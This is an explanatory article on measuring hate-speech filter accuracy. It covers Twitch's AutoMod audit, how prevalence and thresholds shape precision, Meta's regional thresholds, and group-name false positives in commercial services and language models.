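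The way the researchers sorted messages about women adds to the uncertainty. Double counting lowers the misogyny filter's score more than the others', and the race filter gets no credit for recognizing racism in messages that the researchers classified only as misogyny. These include DynaHate's attacks on Muslim women, which the researchers did count as anti-Muslim hate when they measured how well AutoMod protects Muslims. The researchers don't say how many messages fall into two categories, so it is impossible to tell how much these choices affect the ranking.

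The data may also omit some flags. In the paper's screenshots, AutoMod shows a single reason for each held message. If it shows only one reason even when two filters flag the same message, the other filter's flag is missing from the data, and the scores depend partly on how AutoMod selects the reason.

Pre-filtering probably makes the sexuality filter look less selective than it is. Twitch blocked about 740 of the sexuality messages, but some 400 of those were blocked before reaching the filter and so didn't count towards its score. Most of the 400 presumably contained anti-gay or anti-trans slurs, which the filter would have caught easily. If the filter also flagged 300 messages from other categories, its score would be 53% without those 400 messages and 71% with them. The misogyny filter lost almost no messages to pre-filtering, so a correction would leave it even further behind.

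Shukla and colleagues checked whether each of their categories contained messages that belonged in another. For each category, they turned off the matching filter, left the other three on and measured how much AutoMod still blocked. If the misogyny category were full of racist messages, for example, the race filter should block many of them. AutoMod blocked little of any category except sexuality, and the researchers attributed that exception to pre-filtering. They concluded that the categories were good enough for testing the filters.

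This check gives some reassurance that the filters don't routinely flag one another's messages. But it relies on AutoMod to validate the data that the researchers use to judge AutoMod. The race filter misses most racist messages, so it could easily miss an insult to Muslim women in the misogyny category, especially one without a slur. The check also doesn't account for category size, and a low flag rate in a large category can still produce many flags. If the misogyny filter flagged only 5% of the 24,740 race messages, that would be 1,237 flags, more than all the misogynistic messages it caught.

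A full table of counts would resolve much of this uncertainty. The researchers have released their code and data, so others may be able to recalculate the scores with equal weights.

### Harmless sentences

Twitch's guidelines allow words that would otherwise break its rules when people clearly use them in an empowering or affectionate way. In a separate test of whether AutoMod follows this policy, the researchers picked 20 sensitive phrases from SBIC, none of them slurs, and asked the language model GPT-4o to write harmless sentences around them. The sentences included "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way" and one about educating people on the dangers of ISIS. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of the sentences with the hate filters at level 2 and 98.5% at level 4.

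These are striking failures, and holding the sentence about LGBTQ people is hard to defend under any policy. But the percentages are based on only 20 phrases. The prompt asked for ten sentences per phrase, which would make 200 in all. If AutoMod reacts to the phrase itself, though, it is likely to treat sentences containing the same phrase the same way, and the test is then closer to 20 observations than to 200. With 18 of 20 phrases flagged, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 70% to 97%, and even that assumes the researchers picked the phrases at random, when they actually looked for sensitive ones. AutoMod highlights the words that led it to hold a message, and if the researchers chose from those, a high rate was almost guaranteed.

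The 89.5% is therefore not an estimate of how often AutoMod holds harmless messages about minorities. ToxiGen's benign half consists of 20,000 harmless statements about minority groups, and AutoMod flagged only about 2% of them. The researchers had kept only statements that a classifier scored as clearly harmless, so this test is probably too easy. Still, AutoMod evidently doesn't hold every message that names a minority. Its false alarms seem to cluster around certain phrases, and people who use those phrases often will have harmless messages held much more often than average.

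A stricter setting doesn't seem to help much. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, recall of indirect hate was 5.3% at level 1, 6.3% at level 2 and 6.4% at level 4. From level 2 to level 4, the number of harmless sentences that got through fell from about 21 to 3. The researchers compared all five levels only on indirect hate, so a stricter setting might help more in a chat with more slurs.

Shukla and colleagues report one combined figure for all four filters in this test and don't calculate strict precision for any single filter. A streamer choosing which filters to turn on therefore can't tell from these results whether, for example, the misogyny filter holds more harmless messages than the race filter.

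### Changes to AutoMod

The researchers sent their findings to Twitch before publication, and Twitch doesn't appear to have replied in public. The changes it has announced mostly concern how streamers control AutoMod. Streams Charts' *Twitch updates target chat spam boost community streaming* describes sliders for setting up AutoMod quickly. Gaming Careers' *Twitch Gets Smart About Moderation* reports that Twitch has been testing a tool that lets streamers enter a phrase and see how AutoMod would handle it under their current settings. Smart Detection might improve accuracy more because it learns from what a channel's moderators allow and remove. It was in beta during the audit, and the researchers left it out because it needs a history of those decisions.

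A streamer could use the testing tool to learn in advance that AutoMod would hold a sentence about LGBTQ people living freely, and then permit the phrase that triggers the filter. The researchers warn that permitting sensitive phrases could also let hateful messages through, because AutoMod would stop holding the same words when someone used them as an insult.

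## Why equally good filters differ in precision

Category size distorted the selectivity scores in the Twitch audit, and it also affects precision. If two filters make errors at the same rates, the one for the more common kind of hate will have the higher precision, sometimes by a wide margin.

### Bayes' rule for precision

Suppose a misogyny filter has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, in a chat where 1% of messages are misogynistic. Of every 100,000 messages, 1,000 are misogynistic, and the filter flags 800 of them. It also flags 990 of the other 99,000. Of the 1,790 messages it flags, 800 are misogynistic, so its precision is 44.7%.

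Suppose a disability filter has the same recall and false positive rate, but only 0.1% of messages (100 in 100,000) attack disabled people. The filter catches 80 of those 100 messages and wrongly flags 999 of the other 99,900. Its precision is 80 ÷ 1,079, or 7.4%.

The general formula follows from the same steps. As a share of all messages, correct flags equal recall times prevalence, and wrong flags equal the false positive rate times whatever is left over:

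precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ [recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)]

This is an application of Bayes' rule, which reverses a conditional probability. Calculating precision (the chance that a flagged message is misogynistic) from recall (the chance that the filter flags a misogynistic message) requires the prevalence. Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on prevalence, because recall is calculated only from messages inside the category and the false positive rate only from messages outside it. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) makes this point for yes-or-no classifiers in general.

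The two filters make almost the same number of wrong flags, 990 for misogyny and 999 for disability. The disability filter has lower precision because fewer messages contain hate against disabled people. Someone whose message is outside both categories has the same 1% risk of being wrongly flagged by either filter. But a moderator would see about 1.2 wrong flags for every correct one from the misogyny filter and about 12.5 from the disability filter.

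To match the misogyny filter's precision at the same recall, the disability filter would need a false positive rate ten times lower, about 0.1%.

Prevalence also depends on how a service defines its categories. If Twitch split its race, ethnicity and religion filter into three, each new filter would target rarer content, and its precision would fall unless it also produced fewer false positives.

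### Taking prevalence out

The simplest measure that does not depend on prevalence is the likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false positive rate. It is 80 for both filters, meaning each is 80 times as likely to flag a message in its category as one outside it.

In a chat where 1% of messages are misogynistic, the odds that a random message is misogynistic are 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio of 80, giving 80 to 99, or a precision of 44.7%. For the disability filter, the odds start at 1 to 999 and rise to 80 to 999.

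A high likelihood ratio doesn't guarantee a useful filter. The one-slur filter described earlier has a likelihood ratio of 165, compared with 76 for the ordinary misogyny filter in the same invented chat, but it missed 95% of the misogyny.

People who find ratios hard to interpret can instead recalculate precision at a common prevalence. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, give a formula that keeps the correct flags as they are and gives the wrong flags a weight:

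precision at common prevalence = correct flags ÷ (correct flags + w × wrong flags)

w = [actual prevalence × (1 − common prevalence)] ÷ [common prevalence × (1 − actual prevalence)]

Adjusting the disability filter's results from 0.1% prevalence to 1% requires a w of 0.0991. Its 999 wrong flags then count as 99, and its precision becomes 80 ÷ 179, or 44.7%, the same as the misogyny filter's.

Siblini and colleagues checked the formula on credit card data in which 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent. They randomly discarded transactions until fraud reached a chosen share, calculated an ordinary precision-based score, and averaged the results over many runs. The formula gave nearly the same values without the repeated sampling.

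They suggest comparing groups by setting every group's prevalence to the average. The next table does this for the four filters in the invented chat of 100,000 messages, where the average is 0.75%.

| Filter | Prevalence | Precision | Likelihood ratio | Precision at 0.75% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny | 1.0% | 43.3% | 76 | 36.4% |
| Race, ethnicity and religion | 1.2% | 60.0% | 124 | 48.3% |
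| Sex, sexuality and gender | 0.5% | 46.7% | 174 | 56.8% |
| Disability | 0.3% | 24.0% | 105 | 44.2% |

The disability filter had by far the lowest precision, but if all the categories were equally prevalent, it would have higher precision than the misogyny filter. The sexuality filter would replace the race filter as the most precise.

The adjustment isn't perfect when there are several categories, because a filter's false positive rate depends on what else people are posting. The invented misogyny filter flags 36% of the hate about sex, sexuality and gender. If that kind of hate doubled, the filter's precision would fall from 43.3% to 38.4% and its likelihood ratio from 76 to 62, even if the filter and the amount of misogyny stayed the same. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection* (2024) identifies the same problem in scores that average precision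 over several classes, and proposes recalculating them as if every class were equally common. With a full table of counts, researchers can do this by reweighting each column separately.

Adjusting precision to a common prevalence hides how many errors users will see. When a streamer turns on the disability filter, 380 of the 500 messages it holds are held wrongly, even if its precision would be 44.2% at another prevalence. Siblini and colleagues accept that some applications need a measure that reflects prevalence, and they advise keeping the common prevalence close to the real one. On four datasets where under 1% of items were positive, they recalculated precision-based scores as if half were. The resulting model rankings were closer to those from a measure that ignores prevalence than to the original rankings. Adjusted precision is therefore useful for deciding which filter an engineer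 should improve, but actual precision is a better guide to whether anyone should turn the filter on.

### Why benchmark precision doesn't carry over to a live platform

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) describes a simple filter, built from ten keywords, that was run on 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter removed about 57,000 comments, and 58% of those were toxic. It caught only 33% of the toxic comments, yet nearly 95% of its decisions were correct. A filter that removed nothing would have been correct for 94.1% of the comments.

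Their counts imply a false positive rate of about 1.5% and a likelihood ratio of about 22, which is enough to estimate the filter's precision at other prevalences. Two studies of Twitter suggest realistic prevalences. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) took random samples of tweets posted on September 21, 2022, and found that an average of 0.7% were hateful. *NaijaHate* (2024) found that 0.16% were hateful on Nigerian Twitter, compared with 31% in English hate speech datasets.

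The table below uses Bayes' rule to calculate precision at each of these prevalences for the keyword filter and for the invented filter with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

| Prevalence | Where it comes from | Invented filter's precision | Keyword filter's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A balanced test set | 98.8% | 95.7% |
| 31% | English hate speech datasets | 97.3% | 90.8% |
| 5.9% | Comments on news sites | 83.4% | 58.0% |
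| 0.7% | Average in HateDay | 36.1% | 13.4% |
| 0.16% | Nigerian Twitter | 11.4% | 3.4% |

On a balanced test set, the two filters look almost equally precise. At realistic prevalences, the invented filter is about three times as precise as the keyword filter, but most of the flags from either filter are wrong. By the same arithmetic, AutoMod's 86% precision on ToxiGen, where half the messages were hateful, would fall to about 6% in a chat where 1% of messages were hateful.

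These estimates assume that a filter's error rates stay the same on a new platform, but those rates often change. AutoMod's false positive rate was about 20 times as high on DynaHate, which is deliberately tricky, as on ToxiGen. Ordinary chat is probably easier than DynaHate, so a benchmark can make a filter look worse than it would in ordinary use, as well as better. The safest approach is to have people check a random sample of the filter's flags in actual use, which Wei and colleagues describe as statistically simple.

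Tonneau and colleagues tested publicly available models on random tweets, existing academic datasets, and HateCheck, a set of short test cases designed around known difficulties. They drew 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and three annotators labeled every tweet. Average precision, which summarizes a model's precision across all possible thresholds, was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

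Prevalence seems to explain a good part of this. The results for Jigsaw's Perspective service allow a comparison of one filter across four countries where people tweet mostly in English:

| Country | Share of tweets that were hateful | Perspective's average precision |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 42.9% |
| United States | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 9.1% |

Average precision falls as hate gets rarer, except between Nigeria and Kenya, which are too close to rank. The Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets, so its figure is very uncertain. Perspective's average precision, in the right-hand column, is far higher for Indian English than for American English, but much of the difference could be due to prevalence rather than to better detection.

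But a better filter can score higher despite low prevalence. An open-source model trained on Nigerian tweets reached 30.9% in Nigeria, more than three times Perspective's score on the same tweets. That model had an advantage, since Tonneau and colleagues based their labeling guidelines partly on the definition used to train it.

The random tweets were also harder to classify. Offensive tweets, such as insults that don't attack a protected group, were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language or country. They made up about a third of the 50 tweets that the best model scored highest in each sample. A test set with few such posts would understate the false positive rate, so precision on random tweets would fall further than lower prevalence alone would predict.

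Some of the differences between target groups were real differences in recall. Among the hateful tweets that the models missed, attacks over politics were overrepresented in 10 of the 12 samples and attacks over gender in 7. Attacks over religion were underrepresented in 10 and attacks over race in 8. Tonneau and colleagues found that models did better where the academic datasets covered the same targets that people actually attacked, while the amount of labeled data made no clear difference. Their results don't apply directly to a service like Twitch, whose hate policy doesn't cover politics. For gender, though, they suggest that training data that better covers these attacks could help models catch more of them.

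### How thresholds trade precision against recall

When a filter returns scores, its recall and false positive rate depend on the threshold for flagging a message. Raising the threshold removes the flags with the lowest scores. Those flags are usually wrong more often than the rest, so precision tends to rise, but recall falls because some of them were right.

The next table shows an invented filter at three thresholds, applied to a category with 1% prevalence and a category with 0.1%.

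| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 1% prevalence | Precision at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80% | 1% | 44.7% | 7.4% |
| 0.80 | 50% | 0.2% | 71.6% | 20.0% |
| 0.95 | 20% | 0.02% | 91.0% | 50.0% |

If a service uses a threshold of 0.50 for both categories, their precision differs by 37 percentage points. Raising the threshold for the rarer category to 0.95 closes most of that gap, bringing the two precisions to 50.0% and 44.7%. But the filter then catches only 20% of the hate in the rarer category, compared with 80% in the common one. A theorem about fairness measures generalizes this conflict between equalizing precision and equalizing the share of hate caught.

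Different thresholds can also make equally good filters differ in precision. Two such filters for equally common categories would have precisions of 44.7% and 71.6% if one team set its threshold at 0.50 and another at 0.80. An outsider who saw only the precision figures might think that one filter was much better. To avoid this mistake, auditors also need recall, or preferably both precision and recall at several thresholds.

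Raising the threshold gives high precision only if most of the highest-scoring posts are flagged correctly. Tonneau and colleagues found that offensive but not hateful tweets outnumbered hateful ones among the highest-scoring tweets in the samples for Arabic, English, Portuguese, the United States and Kenya, so no threshold would give those models high precision.

Precision also fell sharply at high recall. If moderators reviewed the 1% of tweets with the highest scores, they would find between 20% and 40% of the hate in most samples. To find more than 80%, they would have to review at least 10% of all tweets. At the average prevalence of 0.7%, precision would fall from between 14% and 28% to about 6%.

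### Stricter classifiers for race and skin tone

Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026) had to filter some categories more strictly than others to get similar precision when they built *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, a collection of 527 million Reddit posts about race, skin tone, sexuality, age, ability and body weight. They searched for keywords, then trained a classifier for each subject to discard posts that used those words in another sense, such as "black" in chess. The classifiers detect whether a post is about the subject, not whether it is hateful, so friendly and hateful posts about Black people both count as correct.

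The team wanted less than 10% of the posts on each subject to be irrelevant. In samples taken after the first round of classification, the share of irrelevant posts was 5.5% for age, between 14.5% and 20.5% for sexuality, body weight and ability, 44% for skin tone, and 51% for race. After the team added rules that removed particular phrases, such as "black-and-white", the share was below 10% for every subject except race and skin tone, where it was still about 30% to 40%.

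The researchers then retrained those two classifiers on more examples, penalized false positives more heavily, and kept only posts that scored above 0.6. The share of irrelevant posts fell to 6.7% for race and 5.3% for skin tone. They made these changes together, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the threshold.

On the original test posts, the race classifier's precision rose from 81% to 100%, while its recall fell from 81% to 76%. This is the usual trade-off, and the loss in recall was fairly small for the gain in precision. Oddly, the skin-tone classifier's precision on the test posts fell slightly, from 86% to 84%, even though the samples from the corpus had improved greatly.

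The test posts overstated the race classifier's precision from the start. A precision of 81% implies that 19% of the posts it kept would be irrelevant, but Hemmatian and colleagues found that 51% were. They describe a "long tail" of complex false positives, and a test set of 150 posts would miss many of them. The labeling rules also differed. If two annotators disagreed about a test post, the team generally counted it as relevant, whereas one person judged each post in the later samples. This difference might explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

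### Meta's lower thresholds for Palestinian comments

Services can also set thresholds by where a post's author lives. After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, made its filters more aggressive in the region. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner et al., The Wall Street Journal, 2023) reported that Meta then made them more aggressive again, but only for the Palestinian territories.

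According to newspaper figures cited in a December 2023 letter from Senator Warren's office to Meta's chief executive, Meta normally hid hateful comments only if its system rated them at least 80% certain to break the rules. It lowered this threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, and later to 25% for users in the Palestinian territories.

Meta has confirmed the policy, though the percentages come from the newspaper. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, wrote that Meta had temporarily lowered the thresholds for hate speech and several other policies on content from Israel and Gaza. The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* reported that Meta also confirmed toughening its moderation of Palestinians commenting on Instagram, which it described as a response to a "spike in hateful content". The Times of Israel's *Oversight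 Board rules Facebook wrongfully removed 2 Israel-Hamas war posts* reported that Meta had still not restored the old thresholds as of December 11, 2023. Meta later told the BBC that it had reversed the changes, but did not say when.

Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports that Meta said it needed a lower threshold for Palestinian comments to match its results elsewhere, because more of them broke the rules. Bayes' rule partly supports this argument. Where violations are more common, a filter with the same error rates has higher precision, so a service could lower the threshold somewhat and still match its precision elsewhere.

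However, the "results" Meta wanted to match were apparently the amounts of hateful content that stayed visible. That is a more demanding goal than equal precision. If 1% of comments break the rules and a filter catches 80% of those, 0.2% of all comments are violations that stay visible. If 2% break the rules, the filter has to catch 90% to leave the same 0.2% visible, and lowering its threshold to do so will also hide more harmless comments.

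The argument also depends on whether Meta's percentages are accurate probabilities. If they are, they already account for how common violations are. Of the comments that scored between 25% and 40%, which Meta hid only if they came from the Palestinian territories, between 60% and 75% would then have been harmless. But Schechner and colleagues report that Meta's systems struggled with Palestinian Arabic. A lower threshold would have corrected part of the error if the systems scored hateful comments in that dialect too low, but it would have hidden even more harmless comments if the systems scored those too high.

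Outsiders would need the filter's precision and false positive rate in each region to tell which of these happened. The Oversight Board said only that the lower thresholds made Meta less likely to miss violations and more likely to remove harmless content. In internal messages that the BBC saw, a Meta engineer had worried about "introducing a new bias into the system against Palestinian users".

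## How language about each group produces false positives

The examples so far mostly held a filter's false positive rate fixed and varied prevalence. But the false positive rate also differs between groups, because harmless posts about some groups are easier to mistake for hate. A filter may react to a group's name, so that a neutral sentence about gay people scores higher than the same sentence about Christians. Or it may treat the names alike but misclassify certain kinds of language, such as friendly uses of a slur, that appear more often in posts about some groups. Researchers can separate these causes by changing only the group's name in a sentence.

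### Harmless text that looks like hate

Most of this research relies on *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a test made up of 3,728 short English sentences, 1,165 of them harmless. To choose the content, the researchers reviewed earlier studies and interviewed 21 people at 16 organizations that deal with online hate. They wrote most of the sentences as templates with a gap for a group's name, which they filled with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Each harmless sentence is a small edit of a hateful one, such as "I love immigrants" for "I hate immigrants". Five annotators labeled every sentence, and the researchers dropped any that fewer than four labeled as intended.

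In December 2020, they ran the sentences through Perspective, counting a score above 50% for "identity attack" as a flag.

| Kind of harmless text | Example | Share Perspective wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed slur | A friendly use of the n-word | 71.6% |
| Word with an innocent second meaning | "I had this queer feeling we were being watched." | 36.7% |
| Quotation of hate in order to oppose it | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 84.4% |
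| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die." | 96.2% |
| Neutral mention of a group | "We are a group of [group]." | 15.9% |
| Praise of a group | "[group] are great." | 46.0% |
| Swearing that attacks nobody | "Sh*t, I forgot my keys" | 2.0% |

Newer models do much better on these sentences, but the kinds of text are still useful because they affect some groups more than others. HateCheck has reclaimed slurs for only three of its seven groups (Black people, gay people and women). Only some slurs have an innocent second meaning, as "queer" does. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, leaves out both reclaimed slurs and slurs with innocent meanings because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. A filter could therefore have an unusually high false positive rate for posts about gay people in English but not in another language.

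How often people quote hate against a group or mention it neutrally depends on the group. Posts about religion include a lot of news and politics, which is why AutoMod held a sentence about educating people on the dangers of ISIS.

Filters also flag friendly uses of some slurs more than others. Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective, a commercial system called SiftNinja, and two research classifiers. Three of the four flagged all 19 friendly uses of the n-word, while all four allowed at least 11 of the 15 friendly uses of "bitch".

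### Insults that double as swearing

In the Twitch audit, the misogyny filter probably flagged more hate from other categories than the disability and sexuality filters did. Vocabulary may explain this. People use "bitch" for women, but also for men, rivals in a game and difficult exams. Many racial slurs refer to one group, regardless of who uses them or why. A filter that relies on such words should therefore make different mistakes depending on its category.

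Suppose "bitch" appears in 1,000 messages. In 300 it is part of an attack on women, in 200 it is used in an attack on someone's race, sexuality or disability, and in 500 it is casual swearing that breaks no rule. A misogyny filter that flags the word has a precision of 30% and a category selectivity of 60%. Suppose a racial slur also appears in 1,000 messages, of which 600 are racist and 400 are friendly, reclaimed uses. A race filter that flags the slur has a precision of 60% and a category selectivity of 100%. Reclaimed use lowers the race filter's precision but not its selectivity. General swearing lowers both figures for the misogyny filter because some of it occurs in attacks on other groups.

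If this hypothesis is right, when a misogyny filter flags hate against another group, the message should usually contain a gendered insult, and replacing that insult with a gender-neutral one should remove the flag. A disability filter should make similar errors, since people also use the slur for intellectual disability as a general insult.

Pamungkas, Basile and Patti (2020), in *Misogyny Detection in Twitter*, tested a misogyny classifier that was 91.3% accurate on a set of English tweets. Accuracy fell to 75.9% when they removed its check for sexist slurs, and to 73.8% when they removed its check for words meaning "woman". Removing its count of swear words lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. The classifier evidently depended much more on gendered words than on swearing in general.

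Pamungkas and colleagues examined the classifiers' errors and found that casual uses of "bitch" could cause false positives. They also found that the correct label could depend on the gender of the person insulted. The annotators had labeled a tweet misogynistic for calling Tomi Lahren, a female commentator, a "skank", but they hadn't given that label to a tweet that abused Donald Trump with a crude word for female genitals. A classifier that relies only on the insult can't label both correctly. The researchers didn't count these errors, so their analysis doesn't show how common they are.

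Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, looked for the words that most distinguish hate against each group. They used English posts and comments from four existing datasets, and these were among the top ten words for each group:

- Women: "hoes", "feminist", "sexist", "slut", "bitches".
- Black people: several forms of the n-word, "africa", "blm".
- Muslims and Arabs: "islam", "isis", "terrorist", "bomb".
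- Jews: "holocaust", "israel", "gas", "oven".
- LGBTQ+ people: "transgender", "queers", "bathroom", "gay".

The lists suggest where each filter's false positives would come from. The religious words are also used in news reports and history lessons, while the women's list mixes sexual insults with words that people use to complain about sexism. That list includes "bitches" but not the singular "bitch", perhaps because people use the singular against everybody, though a top-ten list can't establish that.

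The researchers also trained classifiers on hate against one group and tested them on hate against another. The classifiers' F1 scores often fell from over 70 to under 40. Transfer was particularly poor from race and religion to gender and sexuality, and less poor between race and religion. Weak transfer helps category selectivity, because a race classifier that doesn't recognize misogyny will seldom flag it. If the swearing hypothesis is right, transfer should be better from gender to race than from race to gender. Yoder and colleagues don't discuss that comparison, and F1 wouldn't measure it well, since it combines missed hate with false alarms.

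The HateCheck result for "bitch" counts against the hypothesis, at least for general hate filters, which seem to have given the word little weight. A general filter can do this without losing much accuracy, but a misogyny filter probably can't, because gendered insults are among the best signs of misogyny.

None of these studies measures how often a misogyny filter flags hate against other groups because of a gendered insult, so the hypothesis is plausible but unproven. It might be possible to check this for AutoMod using the trigger words that the Twitch researchers recorded.

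### When the name itself sets off the filter

Older classifiers often flagged text just because it named a group. For *Unintended Bias in Misogyny Detection* (2019), Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini trained a misogyny classifier on 4,000 tweets, 45% of them misogynistic. It beat the best system from a recent competition on the same data. They then tested it on 1,464 template sentences that used various words for women, such as "appreciate women" and "hit women". Half of the sentences were harmless and half were misogynistic.

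On ordinary tweets, the classifier gave a random misogynistic tweet a higher score than a random harmless one 72% of the time. On the templates, this fell to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The templates are far simpler than tweets, so the classifier had apparently learned to associate words for women with misogyny without learning much about how the rest of the sentence changes the meaning.

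To correct this, Nozza and colleagues added harmless tweets containing those words to the training data. A measure of how much the false positive rate varied from one word to another fell from 17.5 to 8.8. Adding the same number of randomly chosen tweets lowered it to 12.2, so more than half of the improvement may have come from the extra data. The classifier now treated words for women more alike, but it still struggled to tell an insult from a compliment, and the 63% figure rose only to 64%.

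*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) reports that the first version of Google's Perspective had a similar bias on text containing words such as "gay" and "transgender", and that a later version reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

Training data can easily produce this behavior. Hartmann and colleagues examined posts containing neutral group names in HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and Gab. Annotators had labeled as hateful 97% of the posts that named Muslims, 89% of those that named Jews, and 71% each of those that named women and Black people. A classifier trained on such posts could score well by treating the word "Muslim" as near-proof of hate, but it would then wrongly flag ordinary conversation about Muslims.

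*Divided by discipline?* (2024), a review of research on online sexism, describes a more drastic remedy: replacing gendered words with a neutral tag before classification. This makes sense for a general hate filter but is riskier for a misogyny filter, which has to detect that the target is a woman. The classifier that Pamungkas and colleagues studied lost the most accuracy when its check for words meaning "woman" was removed.

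### Five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues tested commercial services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw (Perspective) for these problems, sending them about five million queries between March and August 2024. The table shows the share of non-hateful posts in four collections that each service flagged.

| Service | Civil Comments (long news comments) | SBIC (social media posts) | ToxiGen (machine-written) | HateXplain (short posts) |
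|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 12.9% | 7.2% | 44.2% |
| Google | 58.4% | 50.3% | 39.1% | 76.8% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 32.0% | 16.4% | 61.2% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 9.0% | 5.6% | 41.1% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 21.8% | 1.2% | 42.3% |

Perspective's false positive rate was 35 times as high on HateXplain as on ToxiGen. Every service did worst on HateXplain, so the kind of text matters at least as much as the choice of service.

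Which group fares worst also depends on the collection of posts. The researchers scored each service by how well it separated hateful from harmless posts about each group. On Civil Comments, all five services scored lower for LGBTQIA+ people than for women. OpenAI, for example, scored 72% for LGBTQIA+ people and 79% for women. On HateXplain, the order reversed for OpenAI (95% and 86%), Amazon and Google. A simple bias against a group's name should not change direction between collections. The scores are imperfect evidence, since they combine false alarms with misses, and Nozza and colleagues had rejected this measure because of its known flaws.

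To test this more directly, Hartmann and colleagues replaced 34 neutral words for minority groups with words for a dominant group, such as "gay" with "straight" and "Muslim" with "Christian". They made about 25,700 pairs from simple templates and 9,200 from HateXplain posts, then compared their scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores most, in every sample and on every service. The effects for women and Black people were fairly small, and words for Latino people often scored lower than "white".

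The effect depended more on the particular word than on the group. "Gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, while "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. "Gay" is also a playground insult, so the services may have been responding to how people use the word rather than whom it describes. Similarly, Google flagged a great many harmless posts about Muslims, but swapping the word "Muslim" made little difference, and the researchers suspect other words in those posts were responsible.

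They then read a sample of 928 false positives from ToxiGen and HateXplain. To see which words had driven each decision, they masked words and measured how the score changed. The table shows the share of each service's false positives in each main category.

| Kind of harmless text | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
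| Description of a hateful topic | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Slur used without hate | 16% | 5% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Opposition to hate | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Reclaimed slur | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Dialect, such as African American English | 7% | 1% | 6% | 7% | 5% |
| Swearing | 2% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 6% |

Perspective made few errors on neutral mentions, possibly because of the work that followed its early failures. Swearing accounts for few errors anywhere, which is further evidence against the swearing hypothesis for general hate filters. But gendered insults did cause some false positives. "Bitch" was among the five words that contributed most to Microsoft's false positives on HateXplain, and "slut" was among the top five for Google.

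These percentages depend on what the two collections contain. A chat where people often use reclaimed slurs would produce many more errors of that kind. The readers judged some of the flagged posts to be hateful, including 13% of those Perspective flagged, so part of the measured false positive rate comes from errors in the labels.

### Changing only the name

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, applied the swapping method to language models. They used the 421 HateCheck templates that exist for all seven groups (325 hateful and 96 harmless), for a total of 2,947 sentences. They also ran the rest of HateCheck, including the reclaimed slurs and second meanings that exist only for some groups. On September 24 and 25, 2026, they asked four models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash) to label each sentence as hateful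 or not and briefly explain why.

All four did well overall. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on hateful and harmless sentences, was between 95.3% and 96.6%.

To isolate the effect of the name, the researchers calculated an excess error for each group:

excess error = average over templates of (error on this group's version − mean error on the other six versions)

An error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. If a model wrongly flags "We are a group of immigrants" but passes the same sentence about each of the other six groups, that template adds 1 to the total for immigrants and subtracts one-sixth from the total for each other group. If the model gets all seven versions right or all seven wrong, the template doesn't change any group's total.

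GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, a difference that looked like bias. Of the 13 sentences about Black people that it wrongly flagged, 8 contained reclaimed slurs. When only the name varied, the excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

Wang and Song conclude that the differences in false positives largely vanish when only the name varies. That is mostly right, but they also attribute the remaining 3.6 points to reclaimed slurs, which can't be correct because the shared templates contain none. Reclaimed slurs can explain only the part of the gap that disappeared. GLM may therefore react slightly to the name as well, though the evidence is thin because the remaining gap amounts to three or four extra errors in 96 sentences.

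The other models showed no clear excess of false positives for any group that the researchers report in detail. MiniMax's excess for immigrants was 2.6 points, with an interval that starts at zero. GLM's false positive rate was 1.2 points lower for women than for the other groups, the opposite of what you would expect from Nozza and colleagues' 2019 results.

MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 sentences (15.6%) that quote hate in order to oppose it, and the errors were spread evenly across groups. Some of its explanations mentioned that the words were quoted but still gave them as the reason for flagging the sentence. It made far fewer of these errors than Perspective, which flagged 84.4% of the same sentences in 2020.

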